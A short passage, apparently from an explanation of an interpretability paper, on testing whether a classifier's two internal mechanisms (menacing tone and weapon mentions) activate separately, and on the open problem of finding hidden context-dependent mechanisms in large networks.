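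Menacing messages that don't mention weapons, and harmless ones that do, would activate one part at a time. This test works because both parts are known in advance in the example. In a large network, a second mechanism may take over only in some contexts, and the paper treats finding interventions that would expose it as an open problem.
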